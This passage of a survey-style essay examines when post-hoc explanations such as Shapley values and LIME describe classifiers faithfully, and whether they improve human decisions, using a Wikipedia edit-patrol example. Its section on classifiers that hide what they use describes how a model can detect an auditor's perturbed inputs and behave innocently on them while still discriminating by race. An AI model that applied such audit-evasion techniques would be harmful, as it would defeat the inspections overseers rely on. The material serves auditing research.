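| Falling classifier | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

The share is +0.35 under both classifiers. Suppose someone who sees that number must guess whether removing another 50 characters would raise the score. She answers "yes" with the same probability *p* in both cases, because the display is the same. She is right with probability *p* for the rising classifier and 1 − *p* for the falling one. These add up to 1 whatever rule she uses, so on average she would do as well by tossing a coin without reading the explanation. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because one feature's function can bend while the others stay fixed. If the baseline is an average over many edits, the curve can change somewhere far from 500 characters to keep that average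 constant.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to several tasks, including finding features that a model ought not to use and advising people on how to get a different output. This worst-case result shows that a rich class contains models on which every reader fails. It doesn't show that the shares mislead for any particular classifier in use. But shares can mislead for simple models too. The altered classifier above has only three yes-or-no features, and its shares still mislead the patroller about registration.

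The theorem doesn't cover LIME, which isn't complete and estimates a local slope directly. It also doesn't undermine Shapley values as a way of dividing up the score.

A developer can avoid the theorem's limits by restricting the model or by testing the classifier directly. If the score is a straight line with slope *w*, the share is *w* times the distance between *x* and its average, so anyone who knows that distance can recover the slope. For direct testing, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a concrete question and running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which they find can beat more complex attribution methods. A program can find out how the score would change if the editor were registered by computing one more score. Computing exact Shapley values for the same edit takes all eight scores and still doesn't answer that question.

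### Which models allow safe conclusions

Research since 2024 has mostly tried to establish when explanations work. Enouen and Liu (2025) prove in *InstaSHAP* that Shapley values can settle every question about a class of models if and only if no model in the class has feature interactions. An interaction is an effect that features have only in combination, such as the extra suspicion that an informal word raises when the editor is unregistered. Shapley values split this effect equally among the features involved, so nobody can tell it apart from their separate effects.

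The rising and falling classifiers have only one feature each, so they have no interactions, yet the share of +0.35 is not enough to tell them apart. The two results are compatible because Enouen and Liu treat the Shapley value as a function over all inputs. A developer who plotted the share at every number of characters could reconstruct the whole curve, but a patroller sees only one point on it.

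Enouen and Liu also propose a practical check. The developer trains a generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per feature, on the same data. If it matches the black box's accuracy, she can generally trust the Shapley values, and if it falls short, she should be wary. They report that additive models, sometimes with terms for a few pairs of features, are often sufficient for tabular data, while the gap in accuracy is very large for images and language. The check is looser than the theorem, because when features are correlated, an additive model can represent some functions that still contain interactions in the theorem's sense. If the additive model passes, there is also less reason to explain the black box, because the developer then has an equally accurate model that people can read.

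Interactions between features can give a decisive feature a share of zero. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples in which one feature alone determines the output and gets a SHAP score of 0. The same problem arises in a simple classifier. Suppose it scores every edit by a registered editor 0.2, while an unregistered editor's edit scores 0 with a reference and 0.8 without one, and all four kinds of edit are equally common. The average score is 0.3. For a registered editor's edit with a reference, the Shapley value of registration is 0 and that of the reference is −0.1. But registration alone sets this edit's score at 0.2, so removing the reference would not change it.

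Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much an explanation narrows down what the model could be. They start with all the models in some class that give the observed score for a given case, then keep only those that would also produce the observed explanation. They call the explanation informative if this makes the set less complex, meaning less able to fit random labels. By this definition, SHAP and anchor rules are informative about shallow decision trees but not about decision trees in general. Counterfactuals are not informative about differentiable functions in general, but become so if the developer guarantees a limit on how fast the score can change. Some explanations also become informative if the developer certifies that they hold throughout a region around the case.

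These results partly offset the earlier negative ones, but they are of limited use for Wikipedia's edit classifier, whose many small trees can together amount to one very deep tree. But Günther and colleagues go further than their definition does when they call explanations without such guarantees "meaningless", because an explanation can rule out many models without making the remaining set less complex. "If the edit had kept the footnote, it would have no flag" may be true and useful for one edit, even if it reveals little about how the classifier treats others.

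### When methods disagree

Developers who check one explanation against another may find that the two conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. They minded when the methods disagreed about which features mattered most, in what order, or in which direction they pushed the prediction, but not when only the numbers differed, since the methods use different scales.

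Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. The right-hand column below shows them applied to two Shapley-value explanations of the invented edit from the previous section. One uses a registered editor as the baseline, and the other an unregistered editor. The first four measures use the two largest shares in each explanation.

| Measure | What it counts | Invented edit |
|---|---|---|
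| Feature agreement | Top features that appear in both lists | 1/2 |
| Rank agreement | Top features in the same position in both | 1/2 |
| Sign agreement | Top features with the same sign in both | 1/2 |
| Signed rank agreement | Top features with the same position and sign | 1/2 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two full rankings, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same relative order | 2/3 |

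They then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on gradients, including integrated gradients, on court records with seven features per defendant, German loan applications with twenty, news articles and photographs. On a neural network trained on the court records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants, so for those defendants one method tended to rank high the features that the other ranked low. On news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. Agreement on photographs depended on whether the methods ranked regions or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP ranked regions almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods that ranked pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

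Some of these measures are hard to interpret without a comparison to chance. For the court records, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features out of seven. Any two lists of five must share at least three features, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6, and random lists would average about 0.71. By contrast, the news articles had about 44 words each, so two random rankings would put the same word in the same position only about 2% of the time, and even a rank agreement of 0.1 is well above chance.

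In a separate online study, 25 researchers and practitioners chose between conflicting explanations of the neural network's predictions. They picked KernelSHAP in 67% of the conflicts that involved it, and a method that multiplies gradients by inputs in 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another 32% concerned which explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven followed personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two suggested measuring which explanation was more accurate. A patroller with no information about the methods has little chance of choosing better than these specialists.

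Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Sarpong and Commey point out that many of the conflicting methods compute different quantities, so agreement would be surprising. They advise checking first that the two methods being compared explain the same output, use the same features and treat absent features the same way. *GRANITE* (2026) traces the remaining conflicts to how methods handle interactions and correlated features, and reduces them by dividing the cases into regions where interactions and correlations matter less. *XALIGN* (2026) confirms that even TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME sometimes disagree on whether a feature raises or lowers the model's output.

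As an earlier remedy, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training the model so that explanation methods agree about it. This may produce a simpler model that is easier to explain. But two methods can agree on a misleading answer. The shares for the invented and altered classifiers, for example, would agree perfectly but still hide how differently the classifiers treat registration.

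Explanations can also change when the method stays the same but the model changes. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models that make the same predictions and finds that SHAP can still attribute those predictions to different features. An update to the model could therefore change the reasons on a patroller's screen without changing any flags.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint, independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) explain one source of this instability. When two features carry nearly the same information, such as the number of characters and the number of words an edit removes, a model can rely on either, and which one it uses may depend on chance during training. Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of such features can be accurate about each model, be stable across models and always place one feature above the other. They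 checked the work with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, but Lean can't show that the assumptions fit real classifiers. They propose averaging Shapley values over several trained models. The average is more stable, but it describes the group of models, and only one of them produced the patroller's flag.

### Classifiers that hide what they use

Many of the altered copies that LIME and SHAP use are unlike anything in the real data, and a dishonest developer can exploit this. For example, an altered copy of an edit might combine a lot of deleted text with no change in page length. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that detect such copies and behave well on them but not on real data.

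They began with a classifier *f* that used nothing but a sensitive feature. On the court records, it labelled every African-American defendant high risk and nobody else. They also built a harmless classifier *ψ* that used an irrelevant feature they had added to the data. Then they made altered copies of the training cases and trained a third model to tell real cases from copies. The disguised classifier *e* combined all of these:

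$$e(x)=\begin{cases}f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real case}\\ \psi(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like an altered copy}\end{cases}$$

The classifier still based its decisions about real defendants on race. LIME's explanation was fitted almost entirely to the altered copies, so it described *ψ* instead. In one example, the coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, and the irrelevant feature got a coefficient of 0.42.

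| Dataset | Irrelevant or harmless feature ranked first by LIME | Sensitive feature displaced from first place in SHAP | Decisions unchanged by the disguise against SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court records | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Crime by community | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German loans | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The classifier disguised against LIME made the same decisions as the original in every test case. The disguise against SHAP was less reliable and changed between 9% and 25% of the decisions. Changing the width of LIME's neighbourhood didn't expose the bias. SHAP still exposed the bias in a classifier disguised against LIME, so a developer would have to know which method an inspector planned to use.

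When the third model could not distinguish copies from real cases, LIME and SHAP both ranked race first again. An inspector can therefore make the attack harder by generating only realistic copies. *SHLIME* (2025) repeats the attack on the court records and reports that some combinations of LIME and SHAP detect the bias better. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, argues that there is a limit to what any audit based on post-hoc explanations can guarantee, though such audits may still be useful.

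An inspector could have detected this deception without an explanation by counting high-risk labels by race on real cases, because the disguise didn't change those labels. Subtler bias would be harder to find this way, since groups can also differ in other recorded features.

The underlying problem can affect Wikipedia's classifiers even though nobody has an obvious reason to disguise them. Training a classifier only on real edits doesn't correct how it scores impossible ones, so its scores for altered copies may be arbitrary, and the explanation uses those scores.

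### Testing faithfulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. A common test deletes features in the order the explanation ranks them. If the ranking is good, the score should fall quickly. The insertion test adds the features to the baseline in the same order, so the score should rise quickly.

In the invented edit, the informal word ranks first by Shapley value, followed by the unregistered editor and then the reference. Deleting them in that order takes the score from 0.40 to 0.06, then 0.03, then 0.05, which averages about 0.047. Deleting the editor's status first would give 0.20, 0.03 and 0.05, which averages about 0.093. No other order gives a lower average than the Shapley order, so the deletion test favours it. Inserting in the Shapley order gives 0.35, 0.60 and 0.40.

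These scores are the same for the altered classifier, except that the 0.20 in the alternative order becomes 0.50. When run in the Shapley order, neither test reaches the two combinations where the classifiers differ. So the explanation gets the best possible deletion score under both classifiers, but a patroller who used it to predict the effect of registration would be wrong about one of them. The tests also use only the order of the features, so an explanation that gave the informal word +0.9 and the editor's status +0.01 would get the same scores.

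Deletion tests use the same kind of unrealistic copies that Slack and colleagues exploited. With their disguised classifier, deleting the irrelevant feature from a copy can reverse the output, while deleting race may have no effect. A deletion test could therefore make the false explanation look faithful.

Remove and Retrain, which Krishna and colleagues describe, avoids unrealistic copies by removing the supposedly important features from the data and retraining the model. If accuracy drops sharply, the features mattered. But the retrained model may rely on different features from the original. If an edit's character count and word count carry the same information, a model retrained without one can use the other, and the test will then suggest that the removed feature was unimportant even if the original model relied on it. The test also requires access to the data and the training process,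 which a bank that buys its classifier from a supplier may not have.

Günther and colleagues also note that a trivial statement can be perfectly faithful. "This edit scored above the threshold" is true of every flagged edit but helps nobody. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, accordingly treat faithfulness as a stand-in only weakly related to what people use explanations for.

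### Faithful or merely plausible

An explanation is plausible if a person finds its reasons convincing. A faithful explanation can look absurd, as when LIME highlighted "Posting" as evidence that a newsgroup message was about atheism. The classifier was using a bad clue, and a more sensible-looking list of words would have hidden the fault. A plausible explanation can also be unfaithful, because the irrelevant feature in the disguised classifiers could be an ordinary one. On the loan data, Slack and colleagues used the loan payment as a share of income, which most people would accept as a reason for a credit decision.

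People who choose the explanation that matches their intuition, as participants in the online study often did, are therefore selecting for plausibility. This works only if the classifier makes decisions the way people do, and explanations are most useful when that is in doubt.

The gap matters especially for language models, which can write convincing reasons for almost any label. Suppose a language model classifies an edit as damaging and explains that the edit removed a source. A developer can restore the source and ask for the label again. If the label changes, the source probably mattered. If it stays the same, the missing source may have played no part, or other features of the edit may have been enough to produce the label. Repeating this check on many edits would show how often the stated reasons affect the labels, but it can't confirm that a written explanation describes how the model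 computed the label.

Older results for text transfer poorly to today's language models. The news classifier that Krishna and colleagues tested was an LSTM, an older and much smaller kind of network. Enouen and Liu report a large gap between additive models and neural networks on language tasks. This is a reason to expect strong interactions between words, and so to be cautious about adding up a share for each word.

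### What the patroller cannot detect

A patroller can catch some faults in an explanation by reading it, but many others aren't visible on the screen. She will notice if a display highlights a word unrelated to vandalism, or if a written reason mentions a deletion that didn't happen.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) gives an example in which explanations change without anyone intending to mislead. It keeps the classifier fixed and replaces each person's exact age with an age band. The predicted class changed in at most 5.8% of cases, but between 45% and 94% of cases, depending on the condition, had a large change in their SHAP values with no change of class. LIME's explanations varied more than SHAP's when the program was rerun, so the changes in them were often no larger than this random variation. A person who sees only one explanation cannot know whether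 a different grouping of ages, or a second run, would have given her a different one.

Somebody with access to the classifier can uncover many of these faults.

| What the explanation can hide | How to find out |
|---|---|
| Changing a feature would move the score in the unexpected direction | Change that feature and score the edit again |
| A different baseline or rounding rule would give a different ranking | Compute the explanation under each choice |
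| An equally accurate classifier would give other reasons | Train several classifiers and compare |
| The classifier treats real edits and altered copies differently | Compare its flags on real edits across groups of editors |
| A written reason cites something the classifier ignored | Change what the reason cites and score the edit again |

A patrolling tool could let patrollers run the checks in the first and last rows by clicking a button. Each click would require one extra score and some of the patroller's time. The other three checks need a developer, because they require control of the explanation software, the training data or a large sample of scored edits.

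## How much an explanation could improve a decision in principle

An explanation takes time to read, so it benefits a patroller only if it leads her to a better action or to the same action sooner. Decision theory can set an upper limit on that benefit before anyone runs an experiment. The calculation requires the possible states of the world, the information the decision maker has, the actions open to her, and a payoff for each action in each state.

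For a patroller, the state is whether the edit is damaging. Her information is the edit, its score and perhaps an explanation. She can revert the edit, leave it, or read it carefully before deciding. Suppose that reverting a good edit costs 3, because it may drive away a newcomer, that leaving damage in place costs 1, and that careful reading costs 0.1 in time. If the score is 0.40 and well calibrated, and reading always settles the matter, her expected losses are:

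| Action | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Revert without reading | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 |
| Leave without reading | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |
| Read, then decide | 0.1 |

She should read the edit. Her only loss is then the time she spends reading, which counts as 0.1. An explanation that halves that time lowers the loss to 0.05, so it is worth 0.05. No explanation can be worth more than 0.1 to her on this edit.

The same explanation leaves her worse off if she acts on it instead of reading the edit. Suppose that with the explanation alone she would judge 90% of good edits and 90% of damaging ones correctly. Her expected loss would be 0.6 × 0.1 × 3 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.22, more than twice the loss from reading. To break even, she would have to judge about 95.5% of both kinds correctly.

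An explanation could help more if she still misjudged some edits after reading them. If she misjudged 5% of each kind, her loss would be 0.21. An explanation that directed her to the disputed fact and halved those errors would reduce her loss by 0.055, even if it saved no time.

The same losses can be applied to the English Wikipedia test counts in the first section, where the classifier flagged 1,125 of 19,445 edits. A patroller with no flags or other information about the edits should leave them all alone, for a total loss of 743. With flags, she should read the flagged edits and leave the rest, for a loss of 112.5 from reading and 331 from missed damage. The flags therefore reduce her loss by about 300, and an explanation that halved reading time would reduce it by about another 56. If she had no time to read any edits, the flags would be worth nothing, because she would leave every edit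 alone with or without them. Leaving a flagged edit would mean an average loss of 0.37, compared with 1.9 for reverting it.

### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues turn this kind of calculation into a general method. They call any piece of information a signal. The value of a signal is the best expected payoff with it minus the best expected payoff without it. For an explanation *Z*, shown to someone who already has the case *X* and the classifier's output *Ŷ*, that is

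$$R(X,\hat Y,Z)-R(X,\hat Y),\qquad R(V)=\mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\mid V=v\bigr]\Bigr]$$

where *s* is the state, *a* the action and *u* the payoff. The formula for *R* describes an ideal reasoner, who knows how often each state occurs with each signal, updates her beliefs correctly and always picks the action with the highest expected payoff.

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation cannot improve the best decision someone could make from the case and the classifier's output. The explanation is a function of those two things, so anyone who has both and knows the classifier could compute it herself. Once she has seen the edit and its score, the Shapley values cannot change her estimate of the probability that the edit is damaging, so her best action stays the same. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) had already called explanations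 a "garbling" of the case and the prediction, meaning a signal that can be produced from another without adding information. The result also holds for LIME, which samples at random, because the random draws are unrelated to whether the edit is damaging.

The score doesn't help this reasoner either if she has all the classifier's inputs. The theorem implies that explanations can help only people whose attention, time or knowledge is limited. It doesn't show that explanations are useless, since real patrollers have these limits and benefit from scores.

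Guo and colleagues describe several such limits. A person may not take in the case fully. She might overlook a deleted footnote, for example, which a highlight could bring to her attention. She may also have sound beliefs but choose badly under time pressure. An explanation could then help her judge whether the classifier is likely to be right, and so how much weight to give it. But someone with no idea how edits, scores and damage are related has no basis for judging an explanation. She needs to be told directly how likely the classifier is to be right.

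The proof covers only explanations computed from information the ideal reasoner already has. If a language model looks up the source an edit cites and reports that the source gives a different date, that report is new evidence, and it could help even an ideal reasoner who had not seen the source.

### Potential and actual gains in two experiments

The method compares three quantities, which the researchers estimate from data.

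| Quantity | Better-informed decision maker | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical value | An ideal reasoner who sees the case | An ideal reasoner who knows only how common each state is |
| Potential value for people | An ideal reasoner who sees the case | An ideal reasoner who sees only what people decided without the explanation |
| Behavioural value | People who see the explanation | People who don't |

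The theoretical value is the same for every explanation, because it measures how much anyone could gain by telling cases apart. If this value is small, no explanation can help an otherwise sensible decision maker much. To compare explanations, Guo and colleagues also calculate how much an ideal reasoner could learn from each one without seeing the case.

The method was applied to two published experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, and in the other, whether reviews of books and beer were positive. Decisions in both were scored by accuracy.

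| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive reviews | Highlighted influential words | +0.10 (0.07 to 0.13) |
| Deceptive reviews | Two similar reviews | +0.08 (0.04 to 0.11) |
| Deceptive reviews | Randomly highlighted words | +0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) |
| Sentiment, books | Four kinds, including expert-written | 0.00 to +0.01 across the four |
| Sentiment, beer | The same four kinds | −0.02 to 0.00 across the four |

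People were poor at spotting deceptive reviews, and their unaided judgements captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value. Influential words and similar reviews could by themselves supply 26% to 39% of what people were missing. Based on the rounded figures, that is a potential gain of 0.10 to 0.16 in accuracy, and participants actually gained 0.08 to 0.10. For sentiment, the explanations contained almost nothing that people's judgements didn't already reflect, with one exception among the book reviews. Guo and colleagues argue that anyone who had done this calculation beforehand could have predicted the disappointing result.

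The random highlights complicate the first case. They gave no information about the review, but accuracy still rose by 0.07, and the interval for that gain overlaps with the one for genuine highlights. Any highlighting probably made people more willing to follow the classifier, which was more accurate than they were. If so, much of the gain came from deferring to the classifier, and people may not have learned to use the evidence in the text.

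The estimates also have a technical weakness. Every review is unique, so the researchers had to group similar texts to estimate how often the reviews in each group were deceptive. They warn that the ideal reasoner's score is a reliable upper limit only if participants also see the grouped version, but participants in these older experiments had read the original reviews.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations work better when they are designed around the information people lack. In the experiment, 421 people estimated house prices before and after seeing a model's prediction. The prediction reduced their average error by 5.96 percentage points with no explanation, by 5.88 with SHAP values, and by 6.94 when the display also highlighted the features that gave the model information people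 lacked. But the researchers had created that gap in information themselves, by renaming two features "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that participants couldn't interpret them.

### Making the answer cheap to check

The halved reading time in the patroller's example fits the argument of Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets people verify the classifier's answer. In their maze example, a program reports that there is a way through. A person would normally have to solve the maze to check this, but if the program also draws the path, she only has to follow the line. She can accept the correct paths and solve the maze herself when the line runs into a wall, so the two together can do better than either alone, even if the program is less accurate than she is.

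A feature attribution rarely allows this kind of check. "Unregistered editor +0.13" is information about the classifier, but the patroller still has to read the edit to find out whether it is damaging. Fok and Weld describe two ways such explanations mislead. The classifier may be wrong for a credible reason, so the person sees no sign of the error, or right for a bad reason, so the person rejects a correct answer or, at best, has to work it out from scratch.

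Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies in a table. In the five where the explanation let people verify the model's answer, people with the explanation outperformed both people alone and the model alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people who saw the model's answer without an explanation also outperformed both. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, so the table is more an illustration of their argument than a test of it.

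Verification can be partial. Fok and Weld suggest that drawing 90% of the path through a maze might be enough, because it still reduces the work of checking. Verification can also be one-sided, since a broken path doesn't prove that the maze has no exit. If a display quotes an insult inserted by an edit, the reader can confirm that the edit is damaging, but the absence of insults doesn't show that an edit is good.

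The experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) support the idea that people weigh the effort of checking. Explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to use. Participants also overrelied less when they earned a larger bonus for accuracy.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows the danger of letting an explanation replace reading the source. In the experiment, 162 people checked answers that a language model had supposedly extracted from news articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, one had three retrieved passages, and one had an explanation of the answer. The same language model wrote the answers and the explanations, but participants were told that a different AI had checked each answer.

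| | Full article | Passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated from the rows above) | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant. But people with the explanation accepted nearly every answer, so they did well on the correct ones but failed to reject most of the wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer counts as a loss of 3 and rejecting a correct one as a loss of 1, which is the patroller's ratio, their average loss is about 0.55, compared with 0.30 for people with the article and 0.29 for people with the passages. The passages saved time because they made it easier to check the source. The prompt told the model to justify each answer, so a more critical explanation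 might have done less harm.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, found that rewording a language model's justifications didn't make its errors easier to spot, but adding outside information did, such as the result of a fact check for factual questions. This is roughly what the theorem about ideal reasoners would suggest, although language models made most of the judgements in the tests. In a study with 19 students, accuracy on mathematics problems was slightly lower with justifications for the answers (0.81) than without them (0.84).

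Guo and colleagues object that an explanation can help without verifying anything, for example by displaying overall performance. A patroller who takes every flag as proof of damage and reverts at once has an expected loss of 1.8 on the edit with a score of 0.40. If she learns that only about 37 of every 100 flagged edits are damaging, she still knows nothing specific about this one, but she may decide to read it before acting. Doing so would reduce her expected loss by 1.7, which is 34 times the reduction from halving her reading time. Verification is therefore not the only way an explanation can help. The verification argument remains a good guide for patrollers who already know how often flags are wrong, since they need a quicker way to judge the edit in front of them.

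### Benefits outside the single decision

An explanation can also teach the task. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 628 people on recommending exercises. It compared ordinary explanations, which justify the system's choice, with explanations of why that choice was better than the one a person would probably make. The second kind improved people's later unaided decisions more, without making their assisted decisions less accurate. The study measured only short-term learning. For a patroller, a lesson that took as long as ten careful readings and then shortened each reading by 10% would make up for the time spent after 100 edits, but a calculation limited to one edit would leave out those later savings.

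Explanations can also reveal a faulty classifier, as LIME did when it highlighted "Posting" in newsgroup messages. The decision is then whether to keep using the classifier, and one discovery can affect thousands of later edits. However, people may need to know what faults to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend image classifiers for use. Some of the classifiers relied on irrelevant marks or background blur. None of the three kinds of explanation tested helped participants who hadn't been warned about such faults. Only one kind helped those who had been warned, and only with visible marks. Irrelevant words may be easier to recognise than blur, so a patroller might do better with text.

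Finally, a decision maker may need reasons to give someone else. Fok and Weld exclude legal duties to explain automated decisions from their argument. A customer who is refused a loan, for example, has to decide whether to appeal. She usually doesn't know the score or the classifier, so an accurate explanation can give even an ideal reasoner in her position new information.

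## Controlled experiments with lay participants

Decision theory sets a limit on how much an explanation could help, but experiments are needed to show what people do with one. Most participants are crowd workers, who complete short online tasks for pay. They judge hotel reviews, house prices or loan applications, and researchers compare their answers with known outcomes.

### The usual design

Researchers randomly assign each participant to one of three groups. The first decides without a classifier, the second sees the classifier's output, and the third sees the output with an explanation. If the third group makes better decisions than the second, the explanation probably caused the improvement. An improvement over the first group could come from the output alone. Some researchers add a fourth group that sees a meaningless explanation, such as the random highlights in the experiment that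 Guo and colleagues reanalysed.

The classifier has to be wrong on some cases, because otherwise participants who accepted every output would score perfectly. Researchers sometimes have to introduce these errors themselves. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), participants predicted which Portuguese university students would drop out. Simple models were right more than 95% of the time, so the researchers made up the outputs in one round and deliberately trained a weak classifier for the next. In both rounds the output was right for 11 of the 15 students. Each participant therefore saw only four wrong outputs, which is enough to compare groups but too few to measure one person's overreliance precisely.

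### Three ways to count reliance

Raees and Papangelis give these formulas for experiments in which people decide once before seeing the output and again afterwards:

$$\text{overreliance}=\frac{\text{right first decisions changed to wrong ones because of the output}}{\text{first decisions that differ from the output}}$$

$$\text{underreliance}=\frac{\text{wrong final decisions despite a right output}}{\text{first decisions that differ from the output}}$$

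The 22 reviewed papers define overreliance in three ways. Ten take what the review calls the traditional view, which counts every accepted wrong output as overreliance. Another ten count only cases where the person and the classifier first disagreed. These papers report relative AI reliance, which is how often people switch when they were wrong and the classifier was right, and relative self-reliance, which is how often they keep their answer when they were right and the classifier was wrong. The other two papers classify each decision by whether the classifier's influence was good or bad. They call it "beneficial over-reliance" when a person drops a wrong answer for a right one, although most of the papers use overreliance to mean a mistake.

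A hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters. A patroller judging 100 edits alone gets 70 right, and the classifier gets 80 right. Both are right on 58 edits, only the classifier is right on 22, only the patroller is right on 12, and both are wrong on 8. After seeing the classifier's output, she switches to its answer on 11 of the 22 edits that only it got right and on 4 of the 12 that only she got right. She changes no other answers.

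| What the count is divided by | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong outputs, or all right outputs | 12/20 = 60% | 11/80 = 14% |
| All disagreements (the formulas above) | 4/34 = 12% | 11/34 = 32% |
| Disagreements where the classifier was wrong, or right | 4/12 = 33% | 11/22 = 50% |

By the first count she follows the classifier too much, and by the other two she follows it too little. Her final accuracy is 77% in every row, above the 70% she reaches alone and below the classifier's 80%. She settled 19 of the 34 disagreements correctly and would have needed 23 to beat the classifier. Settling all 34 correctly would have brought her to 92%.

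Explanations can also be wrong, which makes reliance harder to measure. Raees and Papangelis describe one extension of these measures for cases where the output is right but its explanation is wrong, or the reverse. A person who rejects a right output because its explanation is absurd counts as underreliant, even though she read the explanation carefully.

### Five early experiments and why they disagree

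Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked crowd workers to spot fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right about 51% of the time, and the classifier was right 87% of the time. Highlighting words without showing the classifier's output helped slightly. Showing the output alone raised accuracy to about 62%, and adding a statement that the classifier was highly accurate raised it to about 75%. Adding highlights to the output helped about as much as adding that statement, so the highlights may have worked mainly by persuading people to follow the classifier. Participants would have been more accurate still if they had followed it every time.

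In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) used an income prediction task to compare a display of the classifier's confidence with a feature attribution. The confidence display led people to follow the classifier more when its confidence was high, as they should, but did not make their decisions more accurate. The attribution did neither. The researchers suggest that to improve accuracy, people also need knowledge that the classifier lacks. In the patroller's example, this knowledge accounts for the 12 edits that only she judged correctly. Without such edits, she could not be more accurate than the classifier, however well she used its confidence.

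In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) chose classifiers about as accurate as their participants, so that each had a fair chance to complement the other. The tasks used beer reviews, book reviews and questions from law school admission tests. People working with a classifier did better than either alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the classifier's output, whether it was right or wrong.

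*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested readable models rather than post-hoc explanations. About 3,800 people took part in a series of experiments on apartment prices. The models used either two features or eight but made identical predictions, and only some participants saw how their model worked. Those who saw how the two-feature model worked were better at predicting its output, but they didn't follow it more closely. People who saw a model's workings were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This finding counts against the hope that a readable model lets its user catch errors.

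Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared feature attributions, similar cases and counterfactuals on two tasks: predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, which many people have some ideas about, and predicting the type of forest on a plot of land, which few people know anything about. On the reoffending task, feature attributions met several of the researchers' criteria, including a better understanding of the model and trust that better matched its reliability. On the forest task, most explanations met none of the criteria.

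These results conflict partly because the relative accuracy of people and classifiers differed between the experiments. Suppose an explanation only makes people switch to the classifier's answer more often when they disagree with it. In a task with two possible answers, whenever a person and the classifier disagree, exactly one of them is right. If they are equally accurate, each is right in half of the disagreements, so switching at random doesn't change accuracy on average. With the accuracies in Lai and Tan's experiment, and assuming unrelated errors, the classifier would be right in about 87% of the disagreements. The same increase in switching would therefore produce a large benefit in their experiment and none in the one by Bansal and colleagues.

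Participants' knowledge of the task and the kind of explanation also matter. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) describes an income experiment by Chen and colleagues (2023). When the classifier was right, showing participants similar past cases improved accuracy compared with no assistance. Feature attributions tended to increase overreliance when the classifier was wrong. One reason may be that similar cases, unlike attributions, provide evidence about the case being judged.

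### Making people commit first

Designers can slow down people who accept outputs without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to do this with 199 people choosing ingredients to make meals healthier. Participants either decided before seeing the output, had to ask for it, or had to wait for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. Raees and Papangelis also list such designs among the methods that improved appropriate reliance, whereas attributions, similar examples and displays of uncertainty had no effect.

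People liked these designs less. The benefit went mainly to people with a high need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, so a designer who relies on these designs may fail to help those who most need it.

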